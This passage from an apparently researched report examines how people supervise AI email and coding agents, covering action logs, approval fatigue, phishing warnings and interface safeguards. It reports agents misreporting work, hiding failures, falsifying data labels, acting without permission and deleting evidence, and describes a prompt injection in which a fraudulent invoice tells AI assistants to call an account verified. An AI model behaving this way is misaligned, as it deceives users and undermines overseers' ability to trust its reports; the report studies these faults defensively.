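A score of 1 means the participant changed none of the model's text. The averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations, so participants kept about as much of the text with PaperTrail even though they trusted the model less. They also found PaperTrail harder to use, rating its usability at 4.48, compared with 5.05 for ordinary citations.

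Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a crowded interface in limited time left participants with little attention for editing. That is plausible, but their measure could also have missed a real improvement. A participant who corrected the only wrong figure in a 300-word draft would score above 0.99, almost the same as someone who never read it. To find out whether PaperTrail helped, the researchers would have had to plant errors and count how many of them participants fixed. With only 26 participants, they could also have missed a modest change in editing.

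The 26 participants were probably more diligent than most users, because the researchers had excluded 12 others, some of whom rushed through without using the interface's features. Someone reading a briefing over breakfast would probably behave more like those 12. But opening one email to confirm a date takes far less effort than checking a synthesis of four technical papers, so a source link in a calendar may get more use than PaperTrail did.

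### Why a log is better evidence than the agent's account

Priya needs a record of her agent's actions to check whether it compared the new account number with an old invoice, because a source link can't show her that.

When an agent creates a calendar event, the model writes a request in a set format, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. The software returns a result, such as a success message or an error, and can log the request, the result and the time. The model then generates a closing message to the user, such as "I've added sports day and checked the school's website", in the same way it generates the rest of the agent's output. It normally has the results available, but nothing ensures that the message matches them.

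The log is stronger evidence than the agent's own report because the software writes it automatically, whatever the model later claims. A model that overlooked an error message will probably overlook it again when it describes its work. A prompt injection that steers the agent's actions can also steer its account of them. If the log contains no visit to the school's website, the agent didn't check the site with the tools the software controls.

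Asking the agent a second time is a weak check on its first answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated research task in which the safety organisation Apollo Research found that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated its false claims or failed to correct them.

Logs have limits too. A log can show that the agent opened the old invoice, but not that it compared the numbers correctly. The log also has to be stored where the agent can't change or delete it, since HAT-Lab's compromised email agent deleted the evidence of what it had done. Few people will read a list of software requests, so a product would have to turn the relevant entries into a short statement such as "No earlier invoice opened".

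### How often agents misreport their work

OpenAI's card includes a simple test of whether a model reports that it couldn't do something. The model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool isn't working. OpenAI counts how often the final message fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, the rate was 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate was between 2.5% and 3.3% under various time limits, which OpenAI also sets for its always-on "dots" agents that handle email and recurring jobs.

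To see what this could mean for a user, suppose that an agent fails to complete 20 of 1,000 tasks, and that these rates apply to all of its failures:

| Rate of hiding a failure | Failures reported as done | Chance that a task reported as done isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 77.8% | 15.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.6% | 0.3 | 0.03% |

At the higher rate, checking a "done" message is worthwhile if a hidden failure would cost more than about $80. At the lower rate, the threshold is over $3,800. Honest reporting can save a user a lot of checking, but only for failures the agent has detected, because an agent that misread a date will still report that it entered the right one.

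The rates come from one artificial test and shouldn't be applied to everyday work. The size of the gap also seems to depend on the version of the test, since the main part of OpenAI's card gives Sol's failure rate as ten times Astra's rather than almost 50 times.

OpenAI also tested for misleading reports about coding, including false claims to have completed or verified something. It chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty, and Sol's rate of misleading reports on them was four times Astra's. Anthropic's models also improved. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites the system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June, as reporting that 4.6% of the model's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The two companies used different tests, so these figures don't show which company's models are more honest.

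To examine more ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both of its models and used an automated monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged problems of low or moderate severity in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. Overstated confidence and exaggerated success are typical examples, but the category includes other faults, so the share of misleading reports must be lower. Still, misleading reports seem to occur outside tests designed to provoke them.

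Tests may also understate how often a model misbehaves if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. For this reason, and because it had only three days for the evaluation, Apollo didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

Not every new model is an improvement. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed a product developer's instructions to assert things it knew to be false. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

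*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report by Zeff (2026), describes a model that was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had regressed in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. A user who has learned to trust an agent's "done" messages may therefore have to reassess that trust when the underlying model changes.

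### Better wording for an event and a summary

Here is how an agent could word a calendar event for sports day and a summary of the email about Marlow Roofing's bank account:

| | Poor | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar event | Sports day (confirmed), Thursday 14th, 9:30 | Sports day, Thursday 14th, 9:30. From the school office's email of 2 May: "Sports day starts at 9:30 on Thursday 14th." [Open email] Not checked against the school's website. |
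| Email summary | Marlow Roofing has changed banks. Pay $2,400 to the new account. High confidence. | An email signed "Dan, Marlow Roofing", sent from marlow-roofing.example, says the firm has changed banks and asks for $2,400. [Open email] New account not compared with earlier invoices or confirmed with the firm. |

"Confirmed" and "high confidence" sound as though somebody has checked the facts, when the agent has only read an email. The better calendar event quotes the school, so the parent can check the date without leaving the calendar. The better summary presents the change of bank as a claim made in an email and includes the sender's domain, so Priya has a chance to notice the extra hyphen. It also includes the most important check to make before she pays.

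The details about what the agent didn't check have to be specific to the item, unlike a general notice that summaries may contain mistakes. Where possible, the software should take these details from the log rather than the agent's own report, because an agent that has obeyed a fraudster's hidden instruction could falsely write "confirmed with the firm". The log can show that the agent opened no earlier invoice and sent the firm no message, but it can't show whether Priya has already rung Dan herself.

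The better versions are longer, so a briefing with ten of them would take noticeably longer to read. An agent could keep the full wording for payments, changes of plan and other items where a mistake would be serious, and give only a link for the rest. None of these studies tested wording like this, so it is still unclear whether it would help people catch more faults or just make them warier of everything.

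## Warnings, approval requests and training

Clear wording and source links help only people who are paying attention. Product makers and employers can try to get that attention by putting warnings on suspicious items, requiring the agent to get approval before it acts, or training people in advance.

Warnings have worked best in the field, at least when they are rare and nearly always right. Training has done little. Approval requests can stop an irreversible action, but people who get a lot of them end up approving almost everything.

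### Why a careful person stops reading

Habituation is paying less attention to a warning or prompt because it appears often. Suppose Priya's agent asks for approval before every action, and one request in 200 is bad, such as a reply addressed to the wrong client. If she approves them all without reading, she is right 99.5% of the time. There is also a 61% chance that none of the first 100 requests is bad, in which case reading them carefully would have slowed her down without catching any errors.

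It may be reasonable for her to approve requests without reading them. If each takes ten seconds to read, 200 of them take 33 minutes, or about $17 of her time at the earlier rate of $30 an hour. With an 80% chance of spotting the bad one, reading them all is worthwhile only if a bad action costs more than about $21. A bad action by an agent that mostly files newsletters probably costs less than that. But the request to pay a $2,400 invoice appears in the same box with the same button, and by then she is used to clicking it.

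### What users of a coding agent approve

The best data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which long asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and called this pattern "approval fatigue".

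If one request in 200 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session with the agent, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

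The drop looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't report in its article whether the dangerous command came at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 requests may have clicked through requests faster from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands, so they may have become worse at recognising danger or just less inclined to reject anything. If they rejected 3% of safe commands throughout, the rate at which Claude Code's users reject requests in general, their d′ fell from about 0.9 to about 0.2.

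The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also announcing auto mode, which replaces manual approval with an automated check that reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Adding a tired human reviewer to the automated check would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

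People don't treat every request this way. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands, and they concern what the user wants, which users usually have an opinion about. The rejection rate suggests that people read plans, but not that they are good at finding faults in them. In a study by He and colleagues, participants who reviewed an agent's plans trusted flawed ones about as much as sound ones.

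Many users also turn off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

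Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible and would be a sensible way to supervise an agent, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user was watching closely. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

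The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged roughly five a day or more. People who came to distrust the agent had presumably stopped using it before reaching that many.

Coding is easier to supervise than email. Programmers can run code to see whether it works and review it before anyone else uses it, whereas a sender can't test an email on its recipient before sending it. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, about half of them in software engineering, only 0.8% looked irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and sending emails is routine for an email agent. Users also can't interrupt an agent that prepares their briefing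 while they are asleep.

The 97% approval rate therefore can't be assumed to apply to users of email agents. They may read more carefully, since a message to their boss is easier to judge than a line of code. But the reasons for habituation apply to them too. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, although its published tests cover only coding.

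### Warnings that are nearly always right

Unlike an approval request, a warning can be limited to suspicious items. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested such warnings at a large company whose businesses included logistics and finance. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees during their ordinary work. A random third saw no warnings. Another third saw a short notice above each simulated email saying it looked suspicious, and the rest saw a notice that also listed reasons, such as a mismatch between the sender's name and address.

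| Warning | Clicks | Share of emails clicked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10.1% |
| Short | 1,427 | 3.6% |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 3.3% |

The percentages assume three equal groups, which is very nearly true. Both warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds, a much clearer result than Hu and Wang got from their smaller test on Yahoo Mail users. The difference between the two warnings wasn't statistically significant. Employees seem to have reacted to the warning itself rather than the reasons it gave, much as Pawelczyk and colleagues suspected people do with labels on Instagram.

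The conditions were close to ideal for a warning. Employees saw one about every two months, too seldom for much habituation. The company also put the warnings only on its simulated phishing emails, so they were never wrong. Lain and colleagues point out that some employees may have learned to associate them with training exercises. An agent would sometimes put warnings on sound work, and each false warning would give the user a reason to ignore later ones.

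The result therefore can't be applied to the "external sender" banners that many workplaces put on every email from outside. Suppose someone gets 40 outside emails a day and one in 2,000 is fraudulent. On average, they will see the banner 2,000 times, over 50 working days, for each fraud. The banner correctly identifies every one of those emails as external, but it barely helps them decide which to doubt.

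Placement may also matter. The company's warnings appeared at the top of the email, in the standard Outlook style. A warning beside the link would be in front of readers as they decided whether to click, and one that delayed the click would be harder to overlook. In a briefing written by an agent, the equivalent would be a warning next to the new account number instead of at the top.

### What phishing training achieves

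The same experiment tested embedded training, in which anyone who falls for a simulated phishing email is immediately shown a page of advice. Half of the employees got this page, and they went on to click more than the other half did (3,593 clicks against 3,087, or about 6.1% of emails against 5.2%). They also took more of the dangerous steps that followed a click, such as entering a password (2,730 against 2,155).

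One possible reason is that the page reassured employees. Among those who remembered it in a later questionnaire, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This evidence is tentative, since only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire. Some people similarly took a warning as a sign that the system was well run in the case of the compromised agents.

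In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) found a small benefit from training instead. They analysed eight months of simulated phishing among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. When employees clicked, one group saw an error page and four others saw different kinds of training. On average across the study's ten phishing emails, 13.76% of the untrained group clicked, compared with 12.04% of the trained groups.

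That gap of 1.7 percentage points is much smaller than the differences between the emails. Fewer than 2% of people fell for a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about a change in holiday policy. An organisation that sent the holiday email before training and the password email afterwards, with no untrained group for comparison, could easily have credited the training with a large improvement.

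The 1.7 points measure the effect of the whole programme rather than of the lesson itself. People saw the training only after clicking, and only about 10% clicked in a typical month, so many in the "trained" groups had not yet had any. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material.

People who completed the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email. Ho and colleagues leave open whether good training works when people take it seriously or whether people who finish such exercises are more careful anyway. They also found no link between how recently employees had taken the mandatory annual security course and how often they clicked.

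*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), another study of embedded training in a company, found that falling for phishing had more to do with inattention than with ignorance. Ho and colleagues report that, in follow-up work by Lain's team, trained employees did no better than employees who only got an email warning of consequences if they failed again. If a warning works as well as training, most of the benefit of training probably comes from being reminded.

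This gives reason to doubt the proposal to train people with simulated attacks on their own agents. Phishing lessons also teach people to look for signs such as an unfamiliar sender address, which an agent's briefing may leave out. It may be more useful to teach a routine, such as always phoning a supplier on a known number when its bank details change. Priya could follow that rule even if she noticed nothing odd about the briefing.

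### Rehearsing with an agent that sends email

Another kind of training is practice with the agent itself. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that organises a series of talks. It emails speakers, tracks their replies and proposes next steps, and the user approves the plan, the actions and each draft. Before the agent sends any real email, the user can rehearse with speakers played by an AI model. Each simulated day takes a minute or two.

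The agent also has rules that the user can edit. If they don't cover a reply, for example because a speaker wants to appear over Zoom, the agent stops and asks what to do. It saves the answer as a new rule, so it doesn't have to ask the same question again. This is a good defence against habituation, because the number of requests falls as the user makes decisions.

Ten people, all daily users of generative AI, each spent two sessions on consecutive days using an AI agent to organise simulated talks. Their self-rated reliance on the agent rose from 4.90 out of 7 after the first session to 5.75 after the second. Their comfort with letting it send emails as well as draft them rose from about 3 before the study to 4.3 at the end, but comfort did not change significantly for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. One participant said that needing a clarification usually meant the agent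 had met a situation that wasn't in the plan.

That is a reasonable distinction, and an example of what Lee and See call functional specificity. But the study can't show that the extra reliance was justified, because Long and colleagues planted no faults for people to catch. They also had no comparison group that skipped the rehearsal or the approvals, so reliance could have risen because of either one, or because people got used to the software.

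Some participants checked less or planned to. One said she would spend less time the next day going through replies one by one, and another skimmed because the agent "flags when it doesn't know". In a test on 100 scenarios, the component that decides when to flag was right 93% of the time, so a user who depends on the flags will sometimes miss something.

Two organisers then used the agent for three real events, approving every action. According to an earlier version of the paper, one of them sent some of the longer emails without reading them to the end, because he trusted the agent to match his style. He sent only five invitations that day, so habituation to hundreds of requests can't explain this, and keeping requests few won't guarantee that people read them. He may have trusted the agent simply because the rehearsals had gone well.

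Users rarely see an agent handle anything unusual, and rehearsal gives them that experience sooner than ordinary use would. The surprises in these simulations were late replies, clashing dates and requests for funding, and none of the simulated speakers was trying to deceive anyone. Rehearsals that included forged invoices might teach users more about when to doubt the agent, and researchers could test this by measuring the share of forgeries users caught.

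### When an approval request is worth making

Approvals are still worth keeping because they come while the user can prevent the loss. Even a request that the user reads carelessly can help. Suppose a quick click takes two seconds of the user's time, worth 1.7 cents, and the user catches only 5% of bad actions. If one action in 200 is bad, the request saves money on average when a bad action costs more than about $67.

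Approvals also settle who is responsible. If the agent can't email a client until Priya agrees, the client can hold her to what the email says, and she can't later blame the software for acting alone. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted the final say even over an email they had told the agent to send. But this is fair only if she had a real chance to judge the email. If it was her 180th request of the day, she takes the blame without having had much control.

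Evaluating each approval request separately ignores its effect on the others. If every extra request makes people a little less likely to read the next, asking about a newsletter makes a later request about an invoice less effective. Designers should therefore account for the attention each request takes and save requests for actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

A filter can also cut the number. An early version of Anthropic's automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and caught 83% of actions in which the agent had gone too far. In auto mode, the agent normally looks for another route after a block, but suppose a product asked the user about each blocked action instead. Here is what would happen with 200 actions, one of them bad:

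| | Ask about everything | Ask only about blocked actions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the user sees | 200 | 1.6 |
| Share of requests that are bad | 0.5% | 51% |
| Chance that the user sees the bad action | 100% | 83% |

A user who expects half of the requests to be bad has good reason to read them. If she recognised 80% of the bad ones, she would stop about 66% of all bad actions, compared with the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. The main weakness is that she would never see 17% of bad actions, a figure based on only 52 real cases, all from coding. Anthropic says the filter shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high. For large payments, it would be safer to ask the user every time, whatever the filter decides.

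The request also has to make the check easy. "Pay Marlow Roofing $2,400?" will get Priya's approval even if the account belongs to a fraudster, because she does owe the firm $2,400. If the request showed the new account number beside the one on Marlow's last invoice, she could spot the difference in a few seconds and would know what to ask Dan about.

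## Interface safeguards for inboxes, documents and calendars

Putting a new account number beside the old one gives Priya a way to catch a fraud without having to suspect everything her agent writes. Other changes to the interface could help in similar ways. These eight have at least some support from the evidence:

| Safeguard | Fault it addresses | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mark for the agent in the application's own part of the screen | Forged briefings and notices | Possible false reassurance | Shipped for company senders, proposed for agents |
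| Outside text, links and images separate from the agent's words | A stranger's claim that reads as the agent's | Longer briefings | Proposed |
| A separate identity for the agent | Agent's work under the user's name | One more account to protect | Shipped, partly as a preview |
| Drafts and tentative events | Overreach | An extra step for the user | Drafts shipped |
| Authorship that stays with a passage | Forgetting who wrote what | Clutter | Small tests, partly shipped |
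| One-step links to sources | Misread dates and amounts | Reading time | Tested, with mixed results |
| Interruptions only for serious actions | Losses nobody can undo | Serious actions classed as minor | Shipped, tested mainly on coding |
| An action log written by the software | False reports of finished work | Records that few people read | Partly shipped |

### A mark that a message can't imitate

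The mark that identifies an email as the agent's should appear outside the body, for example in the row with the sender's name, because senders control the body. The email program would add the mark only after confirming that the message came from the agent's real account. A fraudster who copies the layout of the agent's briefing can't put the mark in that row.

A fraudster can still draw a similar mark inside the message. Veit and colleagues catalogue fake interface elements, including password prompts that seem to come from the email program. They warn that an attacker can combine techniques, for example by hiding the real sender information and displaying a false version elsewhere. The mark therefore needs a fixed position where a very long sender name can't push it out of view. A user who opens the briefing in a program that doesn't support the mark would also see no mark on a genuine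 message.

### Keeping a stranger's words separate

Andi Ahmeti, a researcher at Permiso, the company that demonstrated ChatGPhish, argues that the software displaying an answer can stop such attacks more reliably than the model can. In TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, Ahmeti says an attacker needs only one way past the model's defences. The display software can instead follow fixed rules based on where each piece of content came from.

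Ahmeti proposes that software should make links from a summarised page look different from the assistant's own, treat QR codes as links, and not load outside images automatically. The last rule would also protect privacy. In some of Permiso's tests, asking for a summary was enough to make ChatGPT request an image from a server the attacker controlled, which could reveal that someone had read the page.

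These rules work well for links and images, but paraphrase is harder. Once a model has paraphrased Dan's email, the display software can't reliably tell which parts came from Dan. The agent would have to quote the parts that matter most, such as requests, amounts and account numbers. Ordinary software could then check that the quoted words appear in the email and put them in a box with the sender's address.

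### An agent with its own name

If an agent edits a document through Priya's account, the document's history may show the edit as Priya's. If the agent has its own account, the history can show "Priya's agent, acting for Priya", so colleagues know who made the edit and who is responsible for it.

Microsoft's developer guidance describes both agents that use a person's delegated access and "AI teammates", which have their own mailbox and an entry in the company directory. The teammates are available only through the Frontier preview programme. Microsoft marks the teammates' accounts as agentic in the directory, doesn't let them have passwords, and permanently links each one to a parent agent. Outlook or Word could base a visible label on that directory entry, which is much safer than relying on a display name.

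Google introduced something similar for businesses in October. *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini agent can create "coworker" agents with their own storage and addresses at @agents.company.com. These agents can access only what the user or team gives them, which limits the harm a compromised one can do.

But unless the company blocks outside mail to an agent's mailbox, a stranger could write to the agent directly. Microsoft (2025) announced that agents in its preview could receive a notification when someone mentions them in a Word comment, so anyone allowed to comment on a document might also be able to give the agent instructions.

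### Standards for mail that agents send

People outside Priya's company can't look in its directory, so they need a mark in the email itself. Two Google employees have proposed one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the main email standards. Their proposal, *Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026), describes two new header fields, which are lines of information attached to an email. Either one means that an agent sent the message.

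"Agent-of" contains the address of the person or people responsible for the agent. "Agent-attribution" is for software only and can describe more complicated arrangements. If one agent creates another, the new agent should also carry the responsible person's details.

Before using these fields, a mail service must confirm that a valid DKIM signature covers them and that the responsible person's address belongs to the same organisation as the signing domain. For example, an agent at agents.company.example could name priya@company.example, but a fraudster with a different domain could not.

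This rule also excludes some legitimate agents. If an independent firm runs Priya's agent from its own domain, the domains won't match, and recipients' mail services can't use her address. As with other DMARC checks, Priya's employer has to stop one employee's agent from naming another employee.

Chuang and Gustafsson state that the fields don't show that a message is trustworthy. The fraudster at marlow-roofing.example could name an address at that domain and pass every check, and a sender who wants to hide an agent can leave the fields out. The main benefit of the fields is accountability, because someone who keeps getting unwanted mail from an agent can contact the person responsible.

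The proposal is still an experimental draft outside the IETF's working groups, and it expires on 21 December 2026 unless renewed. Participants in the IETF mailing-list thread *Structured Email and AI Agents* have discussed a "From-Agent" field, using the example of one person's assistant writing to another's about a calendar task.

Some companies have started labeling email from AI agents without waiting for a standard. MultiMail's service, described in *Machine-Readable AI Disclosure for Every Email Your Agent Sends*, adds a signed record of who operates the agent and how much human oversight it has. It also adds a simple, unsigned "AI-generated" field, which anyone could forge. In *AI Content Disclosure Header*, Abaris (2025) proposed a comparable machine-readable field for web pages.

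### Leaving the last step to the user

A draft has no effect until the user sends it. A tentative calendar event can work the same way, appearing faintly on the calendar, with no invitations sent until the user accepts it. This wouldn't need a new standard, because the format calendar programs use to exchange events already has a tentative status. It would suit the parent who wanted to decide about sports day before the agent added it.

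As Google Labs described it, the original CC prepared drafts and calendar links but also left this last step to the user. In Outlook, Copilot Chat opens an editable email form when someone asks it to write a message. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the worldwide rollout was due to finish in early June.

Ongoing tasks are harder to turn into drafts for a user to approve. Microsoft also says Copilot can handle scheduling continuously as a user's calendar changes. VPNCentral's *Microsoft turns Copilot in Outlook into an agent for inbox and calendar* reported that these calendar features began reaching preview users on 27 April. An agent that reschedules meetings all week could produce dozens of tentative changes, and a user who has to accept each one may stop reading them.

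Google seems to be working on a queue of Gemini tasks in Gmail. In *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026) found unreleased text in the app for a "Start with Gemini" button and for tasks marked "Needs your input" or "Ready for review". The code suggests that Gemini would wait for confirmation before sending an email or marking a task complete, although features found this way aren't always released. "Ready for review" is a better label than "Done" because it doesn't imply that the work is correct.

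Most items can wait in such a queue until the user has time. The agent should interrupt the user for payments, requests for passwords, actions that can't be undone, and changes that make a later payment dangerous. Suppose Priya's agent must ask before paying a bill but can update a supplier's saved bank details by itself. On Monday, a fraudster gets it to change the details for Marlow, one of her suppliers. On Friday, the agent asks Priya to approve a genuine bill from Marlow, and the account on the request matches the saved one. It would have been much more useful to interrupt her on Monday, before the saved details changed.

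### Records that last

Word's tracked changes and Google Docs' suggestions show an agent's edits only until the user accepts them, so a lasting mark on the agent's figures, dates and names would have to be a separate feature. If a user rounds the agent's $18,000 to $20,000, the mark should change to "edited from the agent's figure" instead of disappearing, as the colour did in HaLLMark.

The record of a claim's source should also follow the claim between applications. *Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026) describes Gemini working inside Gmail, Docs and Calendar with the same memory in each. This is convenient, but a false deadline from a stranger's email could later appear in a document with no sign of where it came from.

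A source link should open the original at the relevant line, with any links in it disabled, because the original may be fraudulent. Contact details need a source too. Droid Life's reviewer liked that CC's email included links and phone numbers. But if the agent copied Marlow's number from the fraudster's email, Priya would reach the fraudster when she called to check. The agent should take the number from an older invoice or from a contact Priya entered, and show which one it used.

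Microsoft Outlook has a Tasks view that shows long-running Copilot work, including agent activity and scheduled chats. It appears in full-page Copilot but not in the side pane. This view helps users follow an agent's progress, but an entry such as "supplier contacted" should come from the software's log.

Companies may get better logs from software that sits between agents and company data, because it can record every request that passes through it. In November, *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) introduced Google's Agent Gateway as part of a set of security controls for business agents. Gerke reported in *Google zieht die Zügel an* that Google will also apply new rules to AI agents' access to its Workspace services from 1 February 2027.

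### A briefing with a fraudulent invoice

Suppose a fraudster at marlow-roofing.example sends Priya the request for $2,400, with a phone number and the hidden line that asks AI assistants to call the new account verified. Without safeguards, her briefing might contain this:

> 10:00 Dentist.
>
> Marlow Roofing has changed banks. Pay $2,400 today to the new account (verified). Questions? Ring Dan on 555 0142.

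With them, the email program would show the agent's mark above the message, and the briefing might read:

An agent's daily summary can show where each item came from and what the agent has done about it. For example, a summary might label a 10:00 dentist appointment as coming from the user's calendar and a payment request as coming from an outside email, with a link to open it. The email, signed "Dan, Marlow Roofing", asks for $2,400 today and says, "We've changed banks, so please use the account details below." Below the request, the summary shows that this is the first email from the sender's domain, marlow-roofing.example, and that the new account ends in 9082, while the account on Marlow's last invoice ends in 4417. It also shows that the agent hasn't prepared a payment or contacted the firm, and includes the phone number from Marlow's last invoice, 555 0199.

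The model writes only the first sentence of the payment item and picks the quotation. Ordinary software can add the sender's domain, a note that the domain is new, and the record of what the agent did. It can also compare the account numbers if both invoices contain them as text, not photographs. If the agent obeys the hidden line and adds "verified", Priya will see that word just above "Firm not contacted".

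The comparison also saves a lot of phone calls. Suppose a small business gets 1,000 invoices, ten of which have a new account number, and several of those ten are fraudulent. Phoning every supplier at $5 a call would cost $5,000. If comparing two numbers takes five seconds, or about 4 cents at $30 an hour, checking all 1,000 invoices costs $42. Phoning the ten suppliers whose numbers changed brings the total to $92.

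Several frauds would still get through. If the fraudster has hijacked Dan's account, the domain will be familiar and only the bank details will look different. Priya might then email Dan to ask about them and get a reassuring reply from the fraudster. A new supplier has no earlier invoice to compare with the current one. And if an earlier fraudulent invoice is already in Priya's records, the "last invoice" could contain the fraudster's account and phone number, which would match the new one.

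Honest errors can also go unnoticed. If the dentist has moved the appointment to 9:00 and the agent missed the email, "From your calendar" is true but the time is wrong. A mark also can't appear on something the agent left out, such as a warning from the real Marlow Roofing about fraudulent invoices. Priya could even read the whole item correctly and still pay because she is in a hurry.

### Do marks just make people more trusting?

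The main objection to visible marks is that they could raise trust without improving judgement. Some evidence supports this. People who missed an attack on their agent often trusted it more if they had seen a warning, although they may have been more trusting to begin with.

A small change in trust could have a large effect on checking. Under the earlier assumptions, with a fault rate of 2%, Priya should check any item where a fault would cost more than $62.50. If the agent's mark leads her to assume a rate of 1%, she will stop checking items where a fault would cost between $62.50 and $125, although the agent is no more reliable than before.

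However, some of the extra trust may be justified. A briefing that really comes from Priya's agent deserves more trust than one that might be a forgery, and a mark based on a proper check lets her tell them apart. Her mail service can also use that check to flag impostors, even if she never looks at the mark. A box around a stranger's claim appears only on some items, so it can help her decide where to look.

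The objection mostly holds for a mark that appears on everything the agent produces. Designers should keep such a mark plain, showing the agent's name without a tick, a shield or a word like "verified". The objection is much weaker for marks that depend on the source or on what the agent checked, provided people don't treat them all as a general warning. Readers in some labelling studies seemed to do that.

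### An experiment in real inboxes

An experiment could settle much of this by measuring hits and false alarms among people who use a briefing agent in their own inboxes. The participants should have used the agent for at least a month, so that it is already familiar. Researchers would randomly give each person one of three versions:

- the ordinary briefing
- the same briefing with a mark for the agent
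- the briefing with the mark, boxes around outside text, and one-step source links

Each person would get 30 briefings of ten items, and six of the 300 items would be faulty. Two would have a wrong date, two would be calendar events the person hadn't agreed to, and two would be payment requests from a stranger. One of each kind would appear in the first half of the study and one in the second, to show whether attention fades.

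Participants would agree beforehand that researchers might alter some of the agent's work, without learning when or how. Waiting a couple of weeks before introducing the first fault would make participants less alert to it. The researchers would send the fraudulent requests from domains they own, and the payment pages would accept no money. They would correct every wrong date before anyone missed an appointment.

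The study also needs correct artifacts that look similar, such as real date changes and genuine bills. The researchers would choose 24 for each person and check them against the originals, because the agent will make its own mistakes. To protect privacy, participants could do this check with a researcher at the end instead of handing over their mail.

A person would score a hit by reporting a faulty item, correcting it or rejecting it as wrong before a deadline. Doing the same to an item with no fault would be a false alarm. Opening the source wouldn't count as a hit if the person then accepted the faulty item. People also delete calendar events that have nothing wrong with them because their plans change, so the software would ask everyone who deletes an item whether something was wrong with it.

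These are some possible results:

| Result | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary briefing | 20% | 5% | 0.80 |
| New design improves judgement | 40% | 5% | 1.39 |
| New design makes people warier | 40% | 15% | 0.78 |
| New design reassures people | 10% | 2% | 0.77 |

Counting only hits would make the second and third results look equally good. The fourth is the result we would expect if the objection is right, so the researchers should also ask participants each week how much they trust the agent. They should also record reading time, since a design that helps users catch one more fault a month may not be worth an extra ten minutes of reading every morning.

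The study would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise in hits, from 20% to 30%, each group would need this many faulty artifacts if every response were independent:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

One person's responses tend to resemble each other, so the study needs more of them. If each person sees six faults and the correlation between their responses is 0.2, the number of responses needed in each group doubles to about 580, which takes 97 people. Comparing d′ takes more people because it also depends on the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 5% in both groups and responses to artifacts without faults are equally correlated, each group needs about 260 people, or 780 in all.

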